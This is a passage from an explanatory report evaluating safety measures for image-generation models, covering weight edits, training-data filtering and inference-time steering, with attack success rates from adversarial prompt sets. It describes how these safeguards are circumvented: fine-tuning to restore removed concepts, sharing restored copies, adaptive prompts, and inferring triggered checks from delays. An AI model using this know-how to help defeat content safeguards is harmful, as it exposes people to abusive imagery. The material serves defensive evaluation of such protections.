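ESD's model relearned Van Gogh's style by about step 100 and could apply it to new subjects, such as a cat. GIFT prevented relearning until about step 600, when the model began to produce pictures that resembled the training images, but even then it couldn't apply the style to a new subject. This helps protect an artist whose style others want to imitate, but it is less useful if the training images are themselves the kind of content the developer wants to prevent.

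Li, Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler method of their own, SHACE. They identified the attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that change least when people fine-tune a model. They left 30 of these heads unedited and put the edit into the rest of the network. Training the edited model on the four dog photographs raised the share of prompts that produced exposed bodies from 2% to 6%, and from 14% to 26% with adversarial prompts.

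Their explanation is that later training tends to restore the stable heads, so an edit stored there is more likely to disappear. But one of their comparisons casts some doubt on this. When they edited a model to remove guns without protecting any heads, the share of prompts that produced guns rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning. Protecting the 30 most stable heads kept it to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones kept it to 4%. Protecting the stable heads worked better only against adversarial prompts. Much of the benefit may come from editing less of the network, regardless of which part is left unedited.

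SHACE held up fairly well under longer training, with guns appearing in 8% of images after 600 steps on dog photographs. Li, Xiong and colleagues don't claim that it would survive training on the removed concept itself. They say the lack of any general guarantee against this is a problem for all weight edits, including theirs.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data appeals mainly because fine-tuning can't bring back something a model never learned. In an early test of this approach, Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers removed explicit images and their captions from the data before training, as *HOSE* (2026) recounts. *HOSE* classes this filtering as non-invasive, along with prompt filters and safety checkers, although unlike them it affects the weights.

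In Gandikota and colleagues' nudity test, filtering the training data roughly halved the number of images with exposed body parts, from 796 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 417 with version 2.0. The test used I2P, a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. ESD, which edits the weights of the older model, reduced the count to 134, though that improvement may not last if someone trains the model further.

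Li, Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the size of the difference depended on the type of prompt. They tried each prompt five times and counted it as successful if human judges found at least one unsafe image. On sexual prompts from I2P, the success rate was 40% for version 1.4 and 32% for 2.1. The difference was much larger on prompts that a program had optimised to evade safeguards, with rates of 85% and 21% in one set. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, which may be why prompts tuned to the old one failed more often.

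Friedrich and colleagues' experiments showed that filtering alone isn't enough. In February, Black Forest Labs (2026) described a broader approach. The company filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that combats online abuse, to remove known images of child sexual abuse. After the main training, it fine-tunes the model over several rounds to suppress certain concepts.

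The company therefore combines filtered data with what amounts to a weight edit. This is probably better than either alone, because filtering reduces what the edit has to suppress. But further fine-tuning could weaken the edit. Most of the tests described here used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, so we can't judge from them how well the protection in a recent FLUX model would last.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging the filtering. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), revised in June, confirms that the company filters for harmful and illegal content but describes the data as a proprietary mix. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers also filter their data. It is less clear how much filtering achieves, given the upward trend in unsafe images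 that Friedrich and colleagues found.

### What it costs to undo each safeguard

Someone who holds the weights can get past any of these safeguards, but some take more work than others.

| Safeguard | What the holder needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A sampler without it | No data or training |
| Ordinary weight edit | Some images and a short round of fine-tuning | ESD failed within two iterations on 200 images |
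| Edit designed to resist fine-tuning | More images, more computing time and probably several attempts | Patronus began to fail at about 2,000 images or 500 iterations |
| Filtered training data | Images of the missing concept and enough training to teach it | No direct measurement in these studies |

Ordinary weight edits are closer to steering than their permanence suggests, because fine-tuning can remove them. Fine-tuning takes some skill, but it is a common hobby among people who run image models at home, and widely used software automates most of the process. It can also remove an edit by accident, so the user doesn't need to know the edit was there. The more important distinction is between safeguards that a few minutes of training can remove and those that take serious effort to remove.

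Even the more resistant edits can be undone with modest resources. For Patronus, ten times the data means 2,000 images instead of 200. That would discourage someone who is merely curious, but only inconvenience a determined person with a suitable graphics card. The published limits also come from the defence's own developers, who had less reason than an attacker to keep looking for an easier way to undo it.

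Users can avoid even this effort by downloading the unedited version if it is public, as it is for the Stable Diffusion models in most of these tests.

### One restored copy is enough for many people

A more basic objection to comparing safeguards by effort is that once one person undoes an edit and uploads the result, everyone else can download it without training anything. It then hardly matters that most people who want the content couldn't restore it themselves. The restored concept might even fit in a LoRA adapter, which is much smaller than the full model.

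This objection seems strongest for content in wide demand, such as nudity. Many users of a popular model know how to fine-tune, so at least one of them would probably try to restore it. Making that ten times harder might delay the first restored copy by days or weeks, but it wouldn't make later copies any harder to get. Steering adds no delay, since the released weights are already unrestricted.

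The extra effort matters more when few people want the removed concept. If a developer removes a little-known illustrator's style, there may be no restored copy of the model to download, so anyone who wants to imitate the illustrator would have to restore the style themselves. The same applies to the likeness of someone who isn't famous, though anyone with enough photographs of that person could teach the model the likeness whether or not the developer had removed it.

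Sharing a restored copy also has obstacles. People have to find it, trust the file and prefer it to the official one, and websites can refuse to host it. The fine-tuning studies measure the resources needed for one recovery but not how many people use the result, so they can't show how much these obstacles matter.

Many users aren't looking for the removed content, and a restored copy on another website doesn't affect them. For these users, an edit works as long as their own fine-tuning doesn't undo it. Preventing this accidental recovery may be more achievable than preventing deliberate recovery, because it is much easier to keep nudity out of a model that someone is training to draw a dog than out of one that someone is training to produce nudity.

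## How well does steering hold when users cannot turn it off?

When a service controls the sampler, steering fails only if a prompt produces an unsafe image despite it. Researchers estimate how often this happens by sending a fixed set of prompts to a steered model and counting the unsafe images. The resulting attack success rate depends on the prompts, the number of images generated from each, and who or what judges whether an image is unsafe.

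### The prompts and the judges

The best-known set of prompts is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which Schramowski and colleagues published with SLD. They chose 26 keywords and phrases covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each, they collected the prompts for up to 250 matching images on the search site lexica.art. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

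Real users wrote the I2P prompts, and most look harmless. A program that detects toxic text flagged only 1.5% of them, so I2P is a reasonable test of unsafe images that appear unexpectedly. However, it overstates how often such images appear in ordinary use, because the prompts came from a deliberate search for unsafe topics.

Other sets contain adversarial prompts, which are worded to get unsafe images out of a model. The four most common are Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion, and researchers use them mainly to test for nudity. The prompts represent attacks by a user of a hosted service who wants an unsafe image and can change only the text.

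A single test can produce tens of thousands of images, so researchers usually use classifiers to count the unsafe ones. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while Q16 uses CLIP to classify images as inappropriate in a broader sense. Some recent studies use larger models such as ShieldGemma, which can process both images and text.

All of these make mistakes. If a share p of the images is really unsafe, and a classifier flags a share h of the unsafe images and a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

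q = h·p + f·(1 − p)

The true share of images that contain the targeted content is p = (q − f)/(h − f), where q is the share the classifier flags, h is its hit rate, and f is its false-alarm rate. False alarms matter most when steering works well, because they can then make up most of the flagged images.

### SLD on I2P

In SLD's original test, for example, Schramowski and colleagues made ten images from each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They note that the classifiers' false-positive rate roughly equals the 9% measured with the maximum configuration. The last column uses the formula above with f = 9% and an assumed false-negative rate of zero.

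| Steering | Images flagged | Estimated share really unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 33% |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 10% |
| SLD, weak | 29% | 22% |
| SLD, medium | 19% | 11% |
| SLD, strong | 13% | 4% |
| SLD, maximum | 9% | 0% |

The maximum configuration may therefore have removed nearly everything, although the zero comes from counting all of its flagged images as false alarms. A negative prompt did about as well as medium SLD. Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompts suppress less than SLD, but their figures support this only for the two stronger configurations.

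An average can also hide prompts that keep failing. Schramowski and colleagues repeatedly drew 25 prompts at random and looked at the worst one. The classifiers flagged an average of 96% of that prompt's images without steering, 72% with strong SLD and 60% with maximum SLD. Either very strong steering still fails on a few prompts, or the classifiers repeatedly make the same mistake on similar pictures.

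SLD also reduced accidental nudity. In the test that combined country names with the word "body", the strong configuration lowered the average share of nude images from 35% to 9.25%, and the share for Japan from over 75% to 12%.

### Steering compared with weight edits

Adversarial prompts are much harder to stop. Yoon and colleagues compared SAFREE with SLD and several weight edits, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates for some of these methods. RECE and Unified Concept Editing are both closed-form edits.

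| Safeguard | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% |
| SLD, maximum | 11.5% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 75.0% | 52.8% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 10.3% | 66.7% | 33.1% | 86.7% | 43.0% |
| RECE | 6.4% | 38.1% | 13.4% | 67.5% | 65.5% |
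| MACE | 2.3% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 18.3% | 17.6% |

Even at its strongest setting, SLD stopped few of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. SAFREE did far better and beat ESD and Unified Concept Editing on all five sets, so a safeguard can leave the weights unchanged and still outperform one that edits them. But MACE, a weight edit, beat SAFREE on all five. Yoon and colleagues object that MACE makes images much worse, which is a fair reason for a service not to use it. On suppression alone, the differences among steering methods and among weight edits are larger than any general advantage of steering over editing.

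SAFREE also works on newer models without further training. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 52.8% to 16.5%, but that of Ring-A-Bell prompts only from 64.6% to 43.0%. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that very indirect prompts can still get past SAFREE.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

Three methods from 2026 were designed for more recent models, and their developers tested them in quite different ways.

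Chrabąszcz and colleagues used ordinary descriptions of harmful scenes, with no adversarial wording. They trained Conditioned Activation Transport on 90% of their 2,300 prompt pairs and tested it on the remaining 230. The share of images that ShieldGemma judged unsafe fell from 33.91% to 6.96% on Z-Image and from 31.74% to 4.78% on Infinity. The Z-Image result is 16 unsafe images out of 230, so the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 11%.

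The method's gate contributed less to these results than its design suggests. The results are the best of several configurations. The best one for Z-Image had no gate, so the learned map seems to have produced most of the effect there without one. The best one for Infinity used the older rectangular box. With the elliptical gate, the unsafe share on Z-Image was 34.78%, slightly higher than without steering, probably because the gate hardly ever opened.

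Xue and colleagues tested SafeDIG on the full I2P set, generating ten images from each prompt. They reported the share of images that were unsafe and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image. The second measure is closer to what a persistent user would experience.

| Model and safeguard | Unsafe images | Prompts with an unsafe image in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, none | 24.7% | 54.0% |
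| FLUX.1, SAFREE | 30.1% | 61.3% |
| FLUX.1, SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, none | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, SAFREE | 36.8% | 67.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, SafeDIG | 25.7% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG more than halved the share of unsafe images on FLUX.1, to 11.5%, but 38% of the prompts still produced at least one within ten tries. The failures were concentrated in certain prompts, since about 71% would have failed at least once if every image had the same independent 11.5% chance of being unsafe. The prompts that failed produced an unsafe image about 30% of the time, so a user who finds one won't need many attempts.

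On FLUX.1, SAFREE did worse than no safeguard. Xue and colleagues had left sexual terms out of its list of unwanted concepts to test how well each method transfers to a new kind of harm. This omission can't fully explain the result, because SAFREE also increased the share of unsafe images for self-harm, which the list did cover, from 29.0% to 38.1%. An operator can't assume that steering developed on one model will help on another.

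Facchiano and colleagues give the clearest comparison for adversarial prompts on FLUX.1. They ran 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 151 P4D prompts with 64 different starting noises. Steering Fields lowered NudeNet's detection rate from 70.67% to 37.32% on Ring-A-Bell and from 55.67% to 24.43% on P4D. ESD lowered it to 41.93% on Ring-A-Bell and 30.97% on P4D.

The best fixed activation vector tested reached 41.77% on Ring-A-Bell, almost the same as ESD. Recalculating the direction at every step gained about four and a half percentage points, a useful but modest improvement. When a vision-language model was asked whether each picture showed nudity, its average probability of "yes" fell from 0.79 to 0.52. By either measure, much of the nudity remained. Prompts that describe intimacy without explicit nudity were among the harder cases.

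### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control* reports the lowest rates on adversarial prompts. Its method, DSC, is an add-on that corrects what SLD or SAFREE does at each sampling step. SLD and SAFREE each use a single description of the unwanted concept to determine what to avoid, whether it is present, how to remove it and when to stop. DSC determines these separately, using the model's current prediction.

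It considers two kinds of correction. One pushes directly away from the unsafe content, and the other does so while protecting the harmless part of the prompt. For each candidate correction a, DSC measures how well it matches the current evidence of unsafe content, and how far it overlaps with the direction b that serves the harmless part:

overlap = max(0, cos(a, b))

DSC rejects a candidate if the overlap is above 0.56, or if the candidate fails either of two further tests, which check whether it is compatible with the prompt and affects enough of the image or text. It then chooses the remaining candidate that best matches the unsafe evidence. The protective version removes part of the overlap:

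a' = a − γ·[(a·b)/‖b‖²]·b

where γ is the overlap divided by 0.56, up to a maximum of 1. For example, take a = (0.4, 0.8) and b = (1, 0). The overlap is 0.45, so γ is 0.8 and the correction becomes (0.08, 0.8). Most of the movement along the harmless direction is gone, while the rest of the push is intact.

In a 50-step run, the correction stays at full strength until step 36, then fades, reaching half strength by step 43. If DSC rejects both candidates, it keeps the original SLD or SAFREE step, so it falls back on the older method when harmful and harmless content are hardest to separate.

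On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rates were:

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

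In the Ring-A-Bell test of SAFREE, the number of successful prompts fell from 22 to two. The MMA-Diffusion result is based on many more prompts and has a confidence interval of 14.5% to 19.0%. No single part of DSC accounts for the gain. Replacing one stage at a time with SAFREE's usual behaviour raised the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion to between 39% and 49%.

They also asked five doctoral students to judge the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had produced them. The table compares the students' judgments with those of four classifiers on images from SAFREE combined with either DSC or a rival add-on, Safety-Guided Flow.

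| Judge | SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | SAFREE with DSC |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| Students | 47.9% | 13.1% |

DSC did better under all five judges, so the improvement is real. But the classifiers' errors change with the method, so no single correction for false alarms would fix both columns. Compared with the students, NudeNet flagged fewer images for Safety-Guided Flow and more for DSC, while ShieldGemma did the reverse.

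The advantage is less certain for other kinds of harm. On CoPro, a set of prompts in seven categories similar to I2P's, adding DSC to SAFREE reduced the share of images that the usual classifier marked as inappropriate from 15.3% to 8.8%. The share that human judges marked as inappropriate fell much less, from 13.0% to 10.7%.

### Why scores from different papers don't match

Ring-A-Bell's attack success rate against SAFREE is 11.4% in Yoon and colleagues' paper and 27.8% in *Decoupled Safety Control*, although both used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rates for other methods also differ between the two papers, with some higher and some lower in the second.

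| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell, Yoon and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell, *Decoupled Safety Control* | UnlearnDiff, Yoon and colleagues | UnlearnDiff, *Decoupled Safety Control* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 11.4% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 35.3% |
| RECE | 13.4% | 17.7% | 65.5% | 28.4% |
| ESD | 52.8% | 45.6% | 76.1% | 42.2% |

These differences are large enough to change the ranking. SAFREE, a steering method, beats RECE, a weight edit, on both sets in the earlier paper and loses to it on both in the later one. On Stable Diffusion 3, however, SAFREE does better in the later paper, with a Ring-A-Bell rate of 27.8%, compared with 43.0% in the earlier one.

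The papers don't explain the discrepancy, which has several likely causes. Researchers often use different sets of prompts from the same benchmark. *DiSCO* (2026), for instance, uses 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell and 451 from P4D, while Facchiano and colleagues use 79 and 151. The sampler, the number of steps and the classifier's threshold can also differ. *Decoupled Safety Control* counts an image as a failure when NudeNet gives nudity a probability above 0.6, and a different threshold could change the failure rate.

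Papers sometimes even report results in different units. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives its I2P results as a total number of detections, 15 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can't be compared directly with a percentage. Unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 39% on I2P in Schramowski and colleagues' test but 17.8% in Yoon and colleagues', probably because Yoon and colleagues looked only for nudity. Comparisons between methods are safer within a single paper, and results that several papers reproduce deserve more weight.

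### Prompts written before the defence

The four adversarial sets all come from papers that first appeared in autumn 2023. Some of their prompts target models that already had safeguards, but none could have been written to defeat a 2026 method. A low attack success rate on these sets shows that a defence resists known prompts, but not that it would resist a user of a hosted service who revises each prompt after seeing the last result.

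Chrabąszcz and colleagues warn that such adaptation may get past steering. There is little direct evidence of how much it would help, and that evidence is mixed. *PromptSafe* (2025), which proposes a gated defence applied to the encoded prompt, found that an attack adapted to this defence raised the share of unsafe images to 9.13%. Another adapted attack caused the gate to give harmful prompts weaker protection than they needed. But that attack altered the encoded prompt directly, which a user who can send only text cannot do.

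*SafeGuider* (2025) describes a defence that checks the prompt for unsafe meaning, and reports that adapted attacks succeeded at most 1.84% of the time. It attributes this to the attacker's conflicting aims of keeping enough unsafe meaning in the prompt to produce the image and removing enough to avoid detection. That explanation seems plausible for a check on the prompt, but it applies less clearly to steering, which has no detector to avoid unless it uses a gate.

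Experience with language models gives more reason for caution. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against text written to override a model's instructions. Several defences that did well against fixed attacks failed in up to 50% of cases against attacks adapted to them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adapted ones only 40, which the researchers had picked for their vulnerability. Still, the published rates for image steering probably reflect what a service could expect before users try to get around its particular defence.

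### Steering alone and with other checks

A success rate on adversarial prompts is a poor guide to how many unsafe images a service would produce, because most users don't send such prompts. If one request in a thousand resembled those in MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE with DSC would let through about 167 unsafe images per million requests. That might be acceptable for mild nudity but not for the most serious content.

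The same rate is a much bigger problem when a user is deliberately trying to get around the steering. One MMA-Diffusion prompt in six still worked, and a service with no other safeguard would let the user keep trying. Steering alone can prevent most accidents and slow deliberate misuse, but these results give no reason to expect it to stop a persistent user.

Besides steering, a hosted service can refuse a prompt before sampling, check the finished picture, keep logs, and limit or close accounts. It can also start from a model trained on filtered data. Schramowski and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.0, one such model, produced even fewer nude images when they added SLD.

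*DiSCO* uses NudeNet to check the first picture, and optimises the prompt to produce a safer picture only if NudeNet finds nudity. Harmless requests mostly pass through unchanged, and the method works on top of whatever safeguards the model already has. But its evaluation counts a picture as safe whenever NudeNet doesn't flag it, so the reported rates leave out any failures that NudeNet misses.

An image check may work less well on pictures that have already passed through steering, so multiplying the failure rates of the two layers may understate how often users receive unsafe pictures. For example, if steering lets through 16.7% and the check misses one unsafe picture in ten, multiplying gives a rate of 1.67%, but only if the check works equally well after steering. The students judged 13.1% of the images from SAFREE with DSC unsafe, while ShieldGemma flagged only 7.2%. Even if all its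 flags were correct, it caught only 55% of the unsafe images. Stronger steering probably leaves more ambiguous pictures, which are harder for a classifier to recognise.

This matters a great deal once a service also limits accounts. Suppose it closes an account after the image check catches three unsafe pictures. If the check catches 90% of them, a persistent user has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of receiving at least one unsafe picture before losing the account. If it catches only 55%, the chance is 83%.

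The steering rate doesn't appear in this calculation because steering changes how often an unsafe picture arises, not what happens to it afterwards. Steering does delay the catches. With a 90% check, a user sending MMA-Diffusion prompts would reach the third catch after about 20 attempts with SAFREE and DSC, instead of three or four without steering. That gives the service longer to notice a suspicious pattern in its logs, and many people would give up before then. Steering also means that fewer innocent users set off the check by accident, so the service can set a stricter limit. Closing accounts after a single catch would reduce the 27% to 10%. Operators who rely on this combination should test the image check on pictures from the steered model, since its accuracy on unsteered pictures may be misleading.

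## What does adjusting strength per request gain and cost a hosted service?

A service that controls the sampler can choose a steering strength for each request, so it can apply different rules to different users while running the same weights for all of them. Steering this way takes more computing time and sometimes lowers image quality.

### One model, many policies

SLD's four configurations range from weak to maximum strength. The weak one might suit an adult artist, while Schramowski and colleagues think children may need the maximum one. A service could offer both from a single checkpoint.

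The operator can also change what the steering suppresses by adding a term to SLD's list, which takes effect with the next request. Yoon and colleagues point out that people with post-traumatic stress disorder may find images of specific things distressing, such as skyscrapers or the deep sea. A service could steer away from skyscrapers for one person who asked, though it would not remove them from everyone's model.

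Weight edits are poorly suited to this kind of variety. If a service lets customers switch ten categories on or off independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and keeping a separate edited checkpoint for each would be impractical. The service could instead store its edits as LoRA adapters and attach the ones it needs for each request. That recovers some flexibility, but someone has to train an adapter for every concept and check that the adapters work together.

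Steering needs testing too. An operator who adds a term to SLD's list doesn't know in advance how well the network has learned it, or which harmless pictures the change will affect. Each strength setting also has its own failure rate, so a service with four settings has four rates to measure.

### Who chooses the strength

There is a big difference between a strength that the operator sets and one that the user sets. A user who can lower the strength to zero is in much the same position as someone running the model at home. A service can avoid this by setting a minimum and letting users choose anything above it:

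strength used = max(operator's minimum, user's choice)

Suppose a service requires at least SLD's weak configuration for adults and its maximum configuration for children. If an adult and a child both select "medium", the adult gets medium and the child gets maximum. The service has to enforce these minimums on its own machines, because passing users' settings unchecked to the Diffusers pipeline would let users control the safeguard.

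Whether the lower minimum strength for adults works as intended depends on how well the service knows who is asking. If anyone can tick a box marked "professional artist", the lower minimum in effect applies to everybody.

Settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the number of sampling steps, can also affect it. *Haste Makes Waste?* reports that FLUX.1 Dev produced detectable nudity in 25.6% of images at its usual 50 steps and 28.1% at 16. When the model's weights had been edited to reduce nudity, the same change in steps raised the rate from 8.2% to 10.0%. The effect is small, and was even smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5. But some services let customers choose the number of steps, so an operator should test steering at the lowest number it allows.

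A "safety level" in a service's menu may control a filter instead of steering, and the two settings can look identical. A stricter filter blocks more finished pictures, while stronger steering changes the pictures themselves, including ones that would have passed the filter.

### What steering costs to run

Yoon and colleagues timed several safeguards against nudity on one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, with 100 sampling steps per image.

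| Safeguard | Time to edit the model | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | about 4,500 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
| Unified Concept Editing | about 1 second | 6.78 seconds |
| RECE | about 3 seconds | 6.80 seconds |
| SLD, maximum | none | 9.82 seconds |
| SAFREE | none | 9.85 seconds |

SLD needs no preparation, but each image takes 3.04 seconds longer than with the model that ESD edited. The edit has therefore paid for itself after

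4,500 / 3.04 ≈ 1,480 images

For SAFREE the figure is about 1,470. Against the two closed-form edits, steering loses its advantage after roughly one image.

At a million images a day, SLD's extra 3.04 seconds per image add up to about 844 GPU-hours daily, or 35 cards running around the clock. That is enough computing time to run ESD's edit about 675 times. Even a service that changed its policy every day would use far less computing time on editing than on steering, so avoiding retraining is a poor reason for a busy service to choose steering. A better reason is that the service has to apply different policies to different requests at the same time.

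These figures are rough. A model with another fine-tuning edit took 5.94 seconds per image in the same test, although editing the weights shouldn't make a network of the same size any faster. Compared with that model, SLD would add 3.88 seconds per image, or about 1,080 GPU-hours a day. Running 50 steps would roughly halve the added time, because nearly all of it comes from work the sampler repeats at every step.

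For SLD, the extra work is a third prediction on top of the two that ordinary guidance needs. This raises the number of network evaluations by half, which fits the measured 45% increase in time. The warm-up period saves no time when momentum is on, since the sampler still calculates the safety term.

### Cheaper and more expensive steering

An extra prediction adds proportionally more computation on a guidance-distilled model. FLUX.1 Dev, for example, learned to imitate guidance, so it takes the guidance scale as an input and needs only one prediction per step. Facchiano and colleagues count two network passes per step with Steering Fields and one without, and say they handle the repulsion term "analogously". But their full formula uses three different predictions, so it would take up to three times the network computation of the unsteered model.

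Running a second large model also slows generation. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to guide Stable Diffusion 1.4 during sampling, which adds 2.69 seconds to each image.

A service can move some of the work into training. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) trains a small network to choose a correction at each step, to keep a generator from reproducing its training pictures. Training takes about 15 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. Generating an image then takes 2.93 seconds instead of 2.30, or 27% longer. A competing method that looks for the neurons responsible for the copying took 104 seconds.

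Adding a fixed vector takes the least compute of the steering methods, because the network runs no extra passes. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured this on diffusion models that generate text. Adding the vector increased the time per sample from 25.66 to 25.73 seconds in one model and from 21.49 to 22.15 in another. Steering with sparse autoencoders increased the time by between 5% and 51%. The largest increase was in a model with few, fast steps, where the autoencoder made up a bigger share of the work. The figures may differ for image generators, but adding a vector to a layer is just as simple in them.

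Gates can save time by limiting slow steering to risky requests. The gate in Conditioned Activation Transport checks only one averaged vector per layer, so it should add little time. *TIDIER* (2026), a method for preventing hateful images, reports measured timings. Late in the run, it decodes and checks a preview. If the preview looks harmful, the program returns to an earlier step and regenerates the rest with a correction.

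On the image model SDXL, checking alone added about 2.2% to the running time. When the check triggered a repair, the time rose from 16.06 to 28.02 seconds, an increase of about 74%. If a share q of requests needs repair, the average increase is

0.022·(1 − q) + 0.745·q

This gives 2.9% when one request in a hundred needs repair and 9.4% when one in ten does. Both are well below the 45% that SLD adds to every request, although the two tests used different models and hardware. The drawback is that a user whose picture needs repair waits 12 seconds longer, and someone probing the service might learn from the delay that a prompt had set off the check.

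### Fast models leave less room for steering

Services can save much more time by using a model that needs only a few steps. If each extra prediction takes 0.03 seconds, as it did for SLD in Yoon and colleagues' test, steering a four-step run would add 0.12 seconds. But the usual kind of guidance tends to fail on these models.

Developers make few-step models by few-step distillation, which trains a student network to do in one to eight large steps what its teacher does in dozens. Students such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo also learn to imitate the teacher's guided output, so guidance is built into the weights and the sampler normally leaves it off. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) applied guidance to Turbo anyway, requesting a Canadian winter landscape in four steps with "lake" in the negative prompt. The image still contained a lake, and the colours of the trees were badly oversaturated.

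Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) explain the failure in *Normalized Attention Guidance*. Guidance relies on the predictions for two prompts sharing most of their structure, so that their difference mainly reflects the concept. This is roughly true with many small steps. After one very large step, each prediction is already close to a complete picture, and the two may have quite different layouts, in which case subtracting one from the other damages the whole image. SLD uses the same kind of subtraction, so it would probably have the same problem.

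Their method, NAG, makes the comparison inside the attention layers instead. A layer computes one output Z⁺ for the user's prompt and another, Z⁻, for the unwanted one, and the sampler extrapolates away from the second:

Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ·(Z⁺ − Z⁻)

It then limits the size of the result and mixes it with the original:

Z_new = a·[min(R, τ)/R]·Z̃ + (1 − a)·Z⁺

R is the sum of the absolute values in Z̃ divided by the same sum for Z⁺. The limit τ keeps the new values from growing too large, and a sets how much of them to use.

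For example, if Z⁺ = (1.0, 0.5), Z⁻ = (0.5, 1.0) and φ = 4, extrapolation gives (3.0, −1.5), three times the size of Z⁺. With τ = 2.5, the limit shrinks this to (2.5, −1.25), and with a = 0.25 the final output is (1.375, 0.0625). The second value, which was higher for the unwanted prompt, falls almost to zero, while the first grows only moderately.

Chen and colleagues tested NAG on FLUX.1 Dev and on six models that take one to eight steps. NAG improved the scores for image quality and for matching the prompt on all seven. But the negative prompt in these tests was "Low resolution, blurry", so the scores are weak evidence of how well NAG would suppress nudity or violence.

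Guo and Du's method, VSF, adjusts the push to each part of the picture. It puts both prompts into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of the values from the unwanted one:

Z = softmax(Q·[K⁺, K⁻]ᵀ/√d)·[V⁺, −α·V⁻]

Q comes from the image, K and V are the keys and values of the two prompts, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the matches between image and text into weights that add up to 1. The correction is strongest where the unwanted object is starting to appear, because more of the attention there goes to the unwanted prompt. For example, suppose V⁺ and V⁻ are both 1 and α = 1. If 10% of the attention in one part of the image goes to the unwanted prompt, the output there is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If 60% does, the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

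They tested it on 200 deliberately difficult pairs of prompts, such as a bicycle without wheels, generating two images per pair. A vision-language model judged the images.

| Method | Unwanted element absent | Rest of the prompt followed | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG, tuned for removal | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| VSF, tuned for quality | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
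| VSF, tuned for removal | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28-step model | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |

VSF took about three seconds per image and removed more unwanted elements than ordinary guidance did on a slower model. At its stronger setting, about one picture in eight no longer showed what the user had asked for, and the unwanted element still remained nearly half the time. Nudity may be easier to remove than a bicycle's wheels, since most pictures of people make sense without it, but we can't tell from this test.

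A more expensive option is to train the missing control into the fast model. *PP-CFG* (He, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) trains a student model that accepts both a guidance scale and a negative prompt. The student keeps the two prompts separate and subtracts the negative prompt's effect from the main prompt's inside each block of the network, so it runs the main image network only once per step. An eight-step version of Qwen-Image trained this way scored 82.4 on a test of whether objects have the right number, colour and position, compared with 87.0 for the 50-step teacher. On a set of 1,000 cases, it removed named objects more often than the teacher did.

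An operator could change the negative prompt of such a model for each request. But the weight on the negative prompt stays fixed during training, and the guidance scale affects both prompts, so the operator would have no separate, trained control for steering strength. Each new base model would also need its own distillation.

Fast models may need more protection. *Haste Makes Waste?* compared fast "student" models with the slower "teacher" models they were trained from, using 1,000 sexually explicit prompts. A detector found nudity in 24.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32.3% of images from its student, Turbo. The rates were 25.6% for FLUX.1 Dev and 32.8% for a four-step student that the researchers trained from it.

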